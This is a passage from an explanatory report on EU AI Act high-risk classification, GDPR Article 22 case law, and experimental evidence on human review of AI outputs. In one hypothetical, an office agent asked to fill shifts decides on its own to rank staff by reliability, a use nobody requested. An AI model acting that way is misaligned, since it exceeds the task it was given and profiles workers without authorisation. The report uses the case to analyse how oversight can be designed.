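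Software that schedules a water company's pumps for the hours when electricity is cheapest would count as high-risk if a fault could leave a hospital without water, even though its purpose of saving money suggests otherwise. The company's engineers would have to analyse what happens when the software fails before its provider could say whether the law applies. That is reasonable to ask of a water supplier, but it takes much more work than looking up an entry in a list.

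The amendment also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I. Article 14 therefore won't apply directly to an AI system that stops an industrial press when someone reaches into it. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. If it does so on time, workers should lose little protection. But the oversight duties for machines and for recruitment software will be in different laws.

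### The draft guidelines of May 2026

The Act required the European Commission to provide guidelines on classification, with a comprehensive list of examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission published only a draft, on 19 May, three and a half months late. Consultation on the draft was due to close on 23 June. According to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission had not published the final version by early December.

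Postponing the high-risk duties made this delay less harmful for companies. But governments had given the missing guidelines as one reason for not changing Annex III, so the delay also held up the first serious look at the list.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) use 451 numbered paragraphs to cover a list of 25 uses and the product route. Much of the text gives examples of systems that are or are not high-risk, and the Commission describes even these examples as non-exhaustive. A company whose software ranks job applicants can still look that use up in the list, but for borderline systems, "narrow", "preparatory" and "materially" need as much interpretation as the White Paper's "significant" did.

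The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the guidelines. A small provider that disagrees with one of their examples may be right, but complying will probably be cheaper than spending years in court. Part of the draft is already out of date, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), which covers regulated products, predates the new definition of a safety component.

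The first question in the checklist in the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* is whether the system is AI. This step can exclude a consequential system before anyone checks Annex III. The Act's definition covers only software that infers how to produce its outputs, so it probably excludes a program that only applies a formula written by officials. Such a program could refuse thousands of benefit claims because of one wrong number in the formula, and the Act would not require anyone to oversee it.

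Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the role of human oversight in classification among the main topics. In the draft, the Commission says that a human in the process does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. Tool B is still high-risk even if a recruiter reads its scores and then makes the final choice.

Providers may find this unfair if they designed the tool specifically to leave the decision to a person. But exempting such tools would be worse, because almost every provider could then avoid the oversight duty by writing "a human makes the final decision" in the instructions. The law also could not require that person to be competent or to have the authority to disagree.

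### General-purpose systems

Whether a system falls under the list depends on its intended purpose, which is a problem for a chatbot that its provider advertises for almost anything. Under the European Commission's draft, if the sales material, instructions and terms present a system as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This holds in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

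A provider can't keep a chatbot out of the high-risk category just by adding a sentence to its terms of service. If the terms forbid using the chatbot for recruitment but an advertisement shows a manager ranking CVs with it, the Commission would treat it as high-risk. Any limits on use have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's material.

This closes an obvious loophole, but a court may reject it. The Act treats reasonably foreseeable misuse as separate from the intended purpose, whereas the Commission's draft uses foreseeability to help decide what a provider intended. A provider could object that failing to mention asylum claims doesn't mean it intended its chatbot to assess them. The Commission's best reply is that a provider who sells a tool for every purpose can fairly be held to that claim.

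Most providers of general-purpose systems will presumably exclude the high-risk uses properly. If a company ignores the exclusion and changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, Article 25 transfers the duties of a provider to that company. If the supermarket chain uses an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants, it has to write the technical documentation, test the system and design it for human oversight, even though it can't look inside the model.

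The July amendment requires the original provider to help such a company by sharing technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot provider that forbids high-risk uses can therefore keep its system out of the high-risk class and also avoid having to help the supermarket. The Act separately requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but a chatbot company has little reason to sign one for a use it has forbidden.

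This is close to the position Google argued for in 2020, when it compared suppliers to brickmakers. It gives companies a strong reason to buy a tool made for recruitment instead of improvising one. But if a case handler pastes a claim into a chatbot, the agency may become a provider without knowing it, and the applicant has none of the protections that the Act would require a provider to put in place.

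### Agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, choosing many of them itself. Management Solutions' consultancy summary, *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, lists complex and agentic systems among the topics on which the draft gives criteria. Annex III has no entry for agents, and it doesn't need one if a system's intended purpose still determines whether it is high-risk. An agent sold for screening job applicants is high-risk for the same reason as Tool B. An agent sold for any office task would be high-risk under the draft's approach to general-purpose systems, unless its provider had excluded high-risk uses.

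The July amendment mentions "Agentic AI" once, in a set of codes for the kinds of technology that outside assessors are qualified to examine. It appears under the code for emerging technologies that no other code covers, and that code doesn't make any agent high-risk.

Agents make it harder to say what counts as one system. Suppose one component extracts facts from CVs, another scores the applicants and a third sends the rejections. The extraction component on its own looks like Tool A and could be exempt, even though the three together reject people with no human involved. Classifying the whole chain by its purpose seems the only workable answer, since a provider could otherwise divide almost any high-risk system into harmless-looking parts.

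The list is harder still to apply when an AI agent chooses the use. A shop manager might ask a general office agent to fill Saturday's shifts. The agent could look through staff records, work out who is most reliable and offer them the hours first. The list's employment section includes allocating tasks based on personal traits or behaviour, but the provider didn't advertise this use and the manager didn't ask for it. A list of intended purposes depends on somebody deciding the use before the system runs. The provider may have to build in a limit that stops the agent from starting certain tasks, or at least makes it ask a person first.

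## Does a general test work better than a list?

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts any decision that meets a general test, whatever the sector, instead of listing the uses that need a human. Organisations have had to apply it since May 2018, and their experience gives some idea of how the AI Act might have worked without Annex III.

### How Article 22 works

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice divided the test into three conditions that must all hold. There must be a decision about a person, it must be based solely on automated processing (including profiling), and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

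A decision that meets the test is unlawful unless one of three exceptions applies:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can insist that a human step in, put their own side of the case and challenge the outcome. For decisions authorised by law, Article 22 mentions only "suitable measures", but the CJEU held that these must include the same rights. If national law allowed it, a benefits agency could let software refuse claims, but a refused applicant could insist that an official look at the claim. By default, Article 22 requires something like the White Paper's human review before a decision takes effect, and its exceptions permit review afterwards.

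The article gives people a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, which could mean they must object first. The Court read it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. This matters because most people refused by software don't know that software made the decision.

### When a credit score is already a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts how likely consumers are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to banks and other firms. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

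If that argument had succeeded, nobody could have given OQ a full explanation. The lender had made the decision but didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, said it had made no decision. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract.

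On 7 December 2023, the CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. It considered the word "decision" broad enough to include this. The scoring was plainly automated profiling, and it affected people significantly because banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. If scoring counted only as preparation, companies could avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another decide on the loan.

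Under the ruling, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how banks use it, and the Court set no percentage threshold. Suppose one bank refuses 98% of applicants below a certain score, while another refuses 55% because its staff also look at payslips. The same score would be a decision at the first bank and possibly not at the second. SCHUFA's legal duties then depend on how its customers use the score, which it may not know.

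According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, Hamburg's data protection commissioner said on the day of the ruling that AI systems, like credit agencies, often prepare decisions that someone else then takes. The supermarket chain's tool, for example, ranks CVs, and a recruiter then chooses whom to interview. Even so, the Court's reasoning suggests that each rejection of an applicant whose CV nobody opened could be an automated decision.

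### When a reviewer is only symbolic

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. The company said a specialist team of employees had examined the suspected fraud, so the decisions were not solely automated. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

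The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that its employees' part was much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and it had not given the drivers a hearing. In the Ola case, the court also treated the company's fraud probability scores as automated decisions, so the drivers were entitled to information about the logic behind them.

The Uber ruling may be most useful for putting the burden on Uber to prove what its reviewers did. A driver who gets a standard email can't know whether someone spent 20 minutes on the file or two seconds. But Uber could have produced training records, notes on individual cases and figures for how often its staff disagreed with the software.

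In June 2022, the CJEU had described in more detail what a proper review requires, in a case about airline passengers (C-817/19). Under an EU directive, airlines send passenger data to national police units, whose software searches for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The directive already required someone to review each match individually, and separately prohibited adverse decisions based only on automated processing. In 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people the software identified turned out to be false matches.

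The Court held that reviewers need clear, precise and objective criteria for verifying a match and for checking that the search did not discriminate. The police units must document their work, and if the reviewer and the software disagree, authorities must prefer the reviewer's result. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change the search criteria without human intervention, partly because reviewers can't properly check a match if they can't find out why the software produced it.

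These requirements are more specific than anything the courts have drawn from Article 22, probably because the directive covers a single use. The judges knew what the reviewers were looking for, what data they had and how often the software was wrong. A general test has to work for loans, jobs and taxi drivers, so a court applying it can say much less about what a reviewer should do.

### What each approach covers

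The general test covered ride-hailing drivers' accounts and credit agencies' scores without legislators having to list them. Annex III now lists creditworthiness and the ending of working relationships, but its duties don't apply yet. The table compares the two approaches in five cases.

| Case | Article 22 of the GDPR | The AI Act's high-risk list |
|---|---|---|
| Banks almost always follow an AI-generated credit score | Covered since the 2023 ruling | Listed |
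| AI refuses someone motor insurance | Probably covered | Not listed, because the insurance entry covers only life and health |
| A program refuses benefit claims using a fixed formula written by officials | Covered | Probably outside the Act, because the program isn't AI |
| AI recommends refusing a benefit, and a handler properly examines the file | Not covered | Listed |
| AI controls a safety component in a power grid | Not covered, because it makes no decision about a person | Listed |

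The second and third cases show the advantage of a general test. Someone who can't get motor insurance can't legally drive and may lose their job as a result, whether a neural network or a formula from 1998 refused them. The last two cases favour the list. Article 22 wouldn't help people who lose power, and it no longer applies once a person takes a real part in the decision, even if that person could do the job better with more time or information.

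### What the general test has cost

OQ complained to the authority in Hesse in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled more than five years later. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out that this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, although the GDPR had applied for five and a half years. During that time, banks, credit agencies and borrowers had to guess what the article covered. The case then went back to Wiesbaden, according to the law firm Michalsons, for the court there to decide whether an exemption in German law allows this kind of scoring.

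The law firm Noerr, in *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score*, wrote that the ruling put great strain on credit agencies' business models. A list would have warned them earlier. If the GDPR had named credit scoring in 2016, SCHUFA could have prepared before the rule applied, and OQ would have known which company had to answer her. Legislators would have had to think of credit scoring, but it was not new and would have been easy to list.

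A general test also tempts organisations to add a reviewer in name only. Suppose a lender's software refuses 200,000 applications a year. If a clerk spends five seconds confirming each refusal, the work takes about 280 hours a year, or a sixth of a full-time job. Examining each application for ten minutes would take over 33,000 hours, or about 20 full-time employees. The five-second check is far cheaper, and unless somebody challenges it, the lender can say that its decisions are not solely automated.

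If the lender gets away with this, applicants are worse off than if it had openly automated the decision, because under the contract exception they could then have demanded that a person look at their case. With the clerk in place, the lender would say that Article 22 doesn't apply, so it owes them no further review under that article. The Amsterdam ruling makes this strategy riskier, but drivers had to go to court to find out that a reviewer's role was symbolic.

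### Taking part and overseeing effectively

Baum and Laux think the wording of Article 22 is part of the problem. They read it as depending on whether a person was present in the decision chain, a test that "a perfunctory gate" can satisfy. Article 14 of the AI Act instead depends on whether people can oversee a system effectively. They conclude that a well-prepared supervisor who can stop or correct a system may protect people better than someone who has to approve every output.

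They are right about the wording. In *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission tells the public that processing is automated when it happens "without human intervention". The definition doesn't mention the quality of any intervention.

In practice, the law is stricter than the wording of Article 22. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that organisations can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam court applied much the same idea to Uber. The difference that Baum and Laux describe is therefore smaller than the two texts suggest, although a driver who relies on Article 22 still depends on a court to look beyond its wording.

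Legislators could put this interpretation into the text. The UK's amended data protection law uses the phrase "meaningful human involvement". According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. But while the UK's definition is better, the UK also weakened protection by relaxing its restrictions on most automated decisions.

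"Effective" oversight of a system can also leave individuals without a review. If the supermarket chain had a recruiter check a random 5% of the low-ranked CVs, that might well satisfy the AI Act. No person would have looked at the other 95%, but Article 22 of the GDPR could help those applicants.

Baum and Laux's claim that an overseer, as such, is never a necessary step in the decision also doesn't fully fit the AI Act, since the two people who must confirm a biometric match are a necessary step. But when a refused borrower uses Article 22 of the GDPR to ask for human intervention, the person who responds corrects a decision the software has already made. Each law contains both kinds of involvement.

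Their best reply is that one person can have two roles. A case handler who must sign each refusal is part of the process, but can also watch for signs that the software is failing. Baum and Laux warn that these roles conflict, because someone who helps run a process may lose the distance needed to criticise it. They suggest adding independent overseers at higher levels to look for patterns across many decisions. At a benefits agency, the handler would examine each proposed refusal, as Article 22 encourages. An official outside the team would monitor the totals, as the AI Act encourages, though neither law clearly requires both checks.

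### The proposal to reword Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The package's amendments to the AI Act became law in July 2026, but those to the GDPR are still under negotiation.

The Commission wanted two changes to the article, one of them to the contract exception. A strict reader could say that automation is never "necessary" for a loan contract, because a bank clerk could make the same decision. The exception would then cover almost nothing, not even an online lender that promises an answer within a minute at two in the morning. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the exception even if a human could have made the decision. If several automated methods were equally effective, it would have to use the least intrusive one.

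Business groups welcomed this as greater legal certainty, and it would settle a real ambiguity. But it would also let a lender with enough staff to review applications stop doing so. Borrowers would keep the right to ask for human intervention afterwards, so for contracts the change would in practice favour reviewing decisions after they take effect rather than before. That is acceptable for a small credit card, but much less so for a mortgage applicant who has two days to sign.

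The Commission also wanted to change the article's structure, replacing the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement of the conditions under which such decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change might make little practical difference at first, since the conditions would be nearly the same. But it could matter a good deal in doubtful cases, because courts usually interpret exceptions to a right narrowly and have less reason to do so when a law lists what is allowed.

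National governments largely sided with the critics on the structure of Article 22. By March 2026, they had dropped the proposal to weaken it from their first compromise text, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a text that keeps the prohibition and explains in a recital that automation can be "necessary" even if a human could decide. The June draft negotiating position, in the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), keeps both the prohibition and this explanation. This seems a reasonable compromise, though it still gives companies most of the freedom they wanted for contracts.

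The governments agreed their final position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was retreating from simplifying the GDPR. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations can begin only once Parliament has its own position. In June, a draft report from two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier civil liberties draft had proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members then tabled amendments, and the privacy group noyb counted over 1,000 on data protection and online privacy in its *Ranking*. Until Parliament and the Council agree, the original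 wording of Article 22 still applies.

Another part of the package could affect Article 22 without changing its text. The Commission proposed letting organisations refuse requests for personal data from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Uber drivers requested their data to defend their rights as workers, and a company might call that an abuse. The June draft from the Council of the EU would instead require the organisation to demonstrate an abusive intention, which would protect workers better. Drivers who can't get their data are unlikely to find out that software closed their accounts, let alone show that the human review was symbolic.

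## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

The Amsterdam court wanted proof that Uber's reviewers played more than a symbolic part. But even reviewers who play a real part can make decisions worse, because they sometimes change correct outputs. In recent experiments, reviewers caught some of the system's mistakes but missed many that looked plausible.

### When review reduces errors

Let *e* be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch and correct, and *w* the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn. Out of every decision made, review removes a share *e* × *c* of errors and adds a share (1 − *e*) × *w* of new ones. It reduces the total only if

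*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

Suppose a benefits agency's software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 (2%) wrong. Reviewers who catch 60% of these errors remove 120, leaving 80. If they also overturn 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, they add 98 errors, for a total of 178. The table shows how this total changes with the rates.

| Software error rate (*e*) | Catch rate (*c*) | Wrongly overturned (*w*) | Errors before review | Errors after review |
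|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 1% | 200 | 178 |
| 2% | 20% | 1% | 200 | 258 |
| 0.5% | 60% | 1% | 50 | about 120 |
| 0.5% | 100% | 1% | 50 | about 100 |
| 0.5% | 60% | 0.2% | 50 | about 40 |

Suppose reviewers wrongly overturn 1% of correct decisions. If the software is wrong 2% of the time, they have to catch at least 49% of its errors, or they will add more errors than they remove. If the software is wrong only 0.5% of the time, they would roughly double the number of errors even if they caught every one the software made. Leaving correct decisions alone therefore matters more as software improves. At the same 1% rate, reviewers who catch 60% of errors reduce the total only if the software is wrong more than about 1.6% of the time.

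Even in the favourable case, avoiding one error takes about 76 hours of review. At ten minutes a file, 10,000 reviews take about 1,670 hours, roughly a full-time employee's working year, and the agency ends up with 22 fewer errors.

The calculation assumes that people review every decision and that all errors are equally bad. The second assumption is often wrong. If the 10,000 decisions are all refusals, an error by the software leaves someone without an income they are entitled to, while a wrongly overturned refusal means the agency pays someone it shouldn't. In the third row of the table, review prevents 30 wrongful refusals and causes about 100 wrongful payments. Review is still worth doing if a wrongful refusal is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a wrongful payment, and many people would say that it is.

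*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds the cost of the reviewer's time. In its model, review is worthwhile if the chance that an output is right is below 1 − *r* − *k*/*L*, where *r* is the chance that an error remains after review, *k* is the cost of the review and *L* is the loss an error causes. If a review costs €5 and leaves a 1% chance of error, the threshold is 98% for decisions where a mistake costs €500 and 89% where it costs €50. An agency that sent every case below 95% to a handler would therefore miss some €500 decisions that are worth reviewing and review some €50 decisions that are not.

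A high catch rate alone is weak evidence that review works. As *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, a checker who rejected everything would detect every error. To judge whether review is worthwhile, one also has to count the good decisions that reviewers wrongly change.

### Biased advice on jobs and loans

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). It first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game that measured whether they repaid a loan. It used the results to train software that predicted how well a job or loan applicant would perform. In 2023 it asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals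 to each choose between two applicants 12 times, and paid them according to how well an applicant they chose had done.

The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups. One group of 460 decided alone. Another 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

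The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the professionals no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women despite the warning.

But they often overrode both systems, partly to suit their own preferences. Even when the software's grades put one applicant clearly ahead, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This is a bad way to use an override, because if reviewers overturn right and wrong outputs at the same rate (*c* = *w*), review reduces errors only when the software is wrong more than half the time.

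The set-up was artificial, since real recruiters see more than six facts about an applicant and don't hire people to add up numbers. But interviews with 13 of the participants suggest that the problem would also arise in real offices. They saw themselves as representing their employer, and put the company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted better guidance on when to override the AI. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), by the Commission's EU Policy Lab, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

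People sometimes follow biased advice very closely. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose candidates from different groups equally often without AI, but picked the candidates favoured by a racially biased AI up to 90% of the time.

### Wrong advice in medicine

Doctors often follow bad advice even when they have the expertise to reject it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

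A hospital can't tell from these numbers how many errors its own radiologists would catch. Systems in clinical use are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and no patient's treatment depended on the readings in the study. Rarer errors could make radiologists less alert, so the catch rate in practice might be higher or lower.

An AI system can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez also covers, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Any agency that asks its staff to look closely only when the software raises an alert runs a similar risk, because staff may take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong.

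The best evidence for combining people and AI also comes from breast screening. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. According to Sánchez, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common. The trial measured the combined performance of radiologists and AI, so it doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught. The combination can do well even if radiologists miss most of those mistakes, as long as the AI makes few and finds tumours that people would have overlooked.

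A trial in lung pathology fits this explanation. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. In only 32 observations, pathologists were less accurate after using the AI. Relying on the software did little harm overall because it was rarely wrong, but it could still harm a patient in one of the cases where it was.

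Chatbots add a difficulty because they give a fluent argument for a conclusion instead of marking a spot on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

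Doctors who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, against 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained errors. The adjusted difference was 14 points. Only half of the cases contained planted errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. Using the chatbot was optional, but about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't stop the errors from lowering doctors' scores.

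Citations can help doctors decide when to believe a chatbot, but they can also mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin conditions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Across 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

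In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. They were therefore checking the AI's advice, but they often accepted a wrong answer when a citation seemed to support it.

Doctors also ignore good advice. In an earlier trial covered by Sánchez, researchers randomly divided 50 doctors into two groups, one with access to GPT-4. On difficult cases, that group scored 76%, the group without access scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a newer randomised trial found that AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but doctors using AI still did not clearly beat the AI alone.

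This matches a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, as described in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026). The meta-analysis covered more than a hundred studies and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do worse than the better one when the AI outperformed the person, and better when it did not. Going by the inequality, one reason may be that better software leaves reviewers fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil.

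The chatbots in these trials are weaker than the best models of late 2026. Newer models should give wrong advice less often, but doctors won't necessarily be better at recognising it.

### Errors that are hard to see

How many errors reviewers catch depends partly on what the errors look like. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested this with four commercial face recognition algorithms of similar accuracy. They collected pairs of photographs that showed different people but that an algorithm would have matched. Then 801 volunteers without special training each judged 12 pairs, nine false matches and three genuine ones. The volunteers didn't see the algorithm's decision, so the study measured whether they could recognise the errors when automation bias wasn't a factor.

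The volunteers caught some of the false matches, but fewer at stricter security settings. A stricter setting lets through fewer false matches, and those that remain tend to be the closest lookalikes. So an organisation that tightens the setting gets fewer false matches but also less help from its reviewers.

This weakens the case for the AI Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match. In the earlier stadium example, two reviewers whose errors were independent would both confirm about one false match in every two searches. But suppose 40 of the 50 false matches are easy to reject and the other ten are such close lookalikes that each reviewer confirms half of them. One reviewer would still confirm five false matches per search, and two reviewers would both confirm two or three, about five times as many as before. A second reviewer still helps, but less than if their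 errors were independent, because both tend to make mistakes on the same faces.

Reviewers also did better with some algorithms than with others, although all four were about equally accurate. Something similar seems true of AI agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A buyer who compares only accuracy could choose the system that needs about a third more checking.

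The same paper describes a study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote software. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies, which found that people reading an agent's step-by-step record missed small errors with large consequences. With a new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. An agency that asked its handlers whether a new screen had improved their reviews could easily be misled by their confidence.

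*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks. A real case handler can phone the applicant and may know the local employer, which should help. But the handler also has a queue of cases and a target to meet, and may have years of experience in which the software was nearly always right. The experiments therefore show fairly well how review can fail, but they can't establish what share of the system's mistakes reviewers in a particular office catch.

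### Do reviewers lose their skills?

People who rely on software for years may become worse at the task and so less able to check the software's work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI helps doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a study of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients could explain part of the fall.

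Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the periods before and after AI use.

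The Norwegian results are consistent with a modest loss of skill, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate, at least on the Norwegian study's measure. The inexperienced doctors also had many more months of practice by the end, which could have hidden a small loss. So it isn't yet clear that working with AI makes doctors worse when they work without it. An agency worried about this could have its handlers decide a few claims each week before running them through the software. The handlers would stay in practice, and the agency would notice if their decisions got worse.

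### What organisations wrongly assume

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) examines mistaken assumptions about oversight, using cases that involve simple rule-based programs as well as AI. One assumption is that people who are allowed to override a system can do so in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used software to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers were allowed to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

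Another assumption is that reviewers will want to protect the people affected. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a program compared tax records with what welfare recipients had reported and produced debt notices. Employees were supposed to check the notices and had the power to stop wrong ones, but management gave them a reason not to by setting targets for the number issued, and many processed notices without a proper review.

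Organisations may also expect a system to hand over to a person when a case is too difficult for it. Software often can't detect such cases on its own, so designers have to build in the handover. For example, a benefits system could pass a claim to a handler whenever the income records contradict the application.

The most damaging assumption may be that human review can make up for a faulty system. An organisation that believes this has less reason to test its software before using it, and then leaves reviewers to find subtle errors that the tests should have revealed. The EDPS picked its cases to illustrate failures, so they can't show how common such failures are. But in several of them, the reviewers' working conditions mattered more than any weakness in their judgement.

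The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the system's decisions, real freedom to override them, and intentions that fit the role. Article 26 of the AI Act covers much of this but does not mention intentions. A handler can have all the competence, training, authority and support the article requires and still approve every file if their bonus depends on speed.

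### What makes review better

The simplest improvement is to give reviewers more time. The EDPS notes that people in a hurry are more likely to accept a computer's answer without looking for contrary evidence. How much time reviewers need depends on the task. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving is quicker than judging whether the driver broke the law. None of these experiments establishes how many minutes a benefits claim requires, so an agency would have to try several limits and compare the results.

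Office targets can undermine reviewers' *authority* to override the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that where managers measure how many cases staff process, overriding the system should not harm their careers. If each override takes 15 minutes and each approval takes two, a handler who does the job properly will look slow unless the manager adjusts the target.

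The effort of disagreeing can affect how many mistakes people catch, even when nobody's career is at stake. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions for emissions figures taken from company reports. When participants had to correct each error they flagged, they became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall than those who favoured automation.

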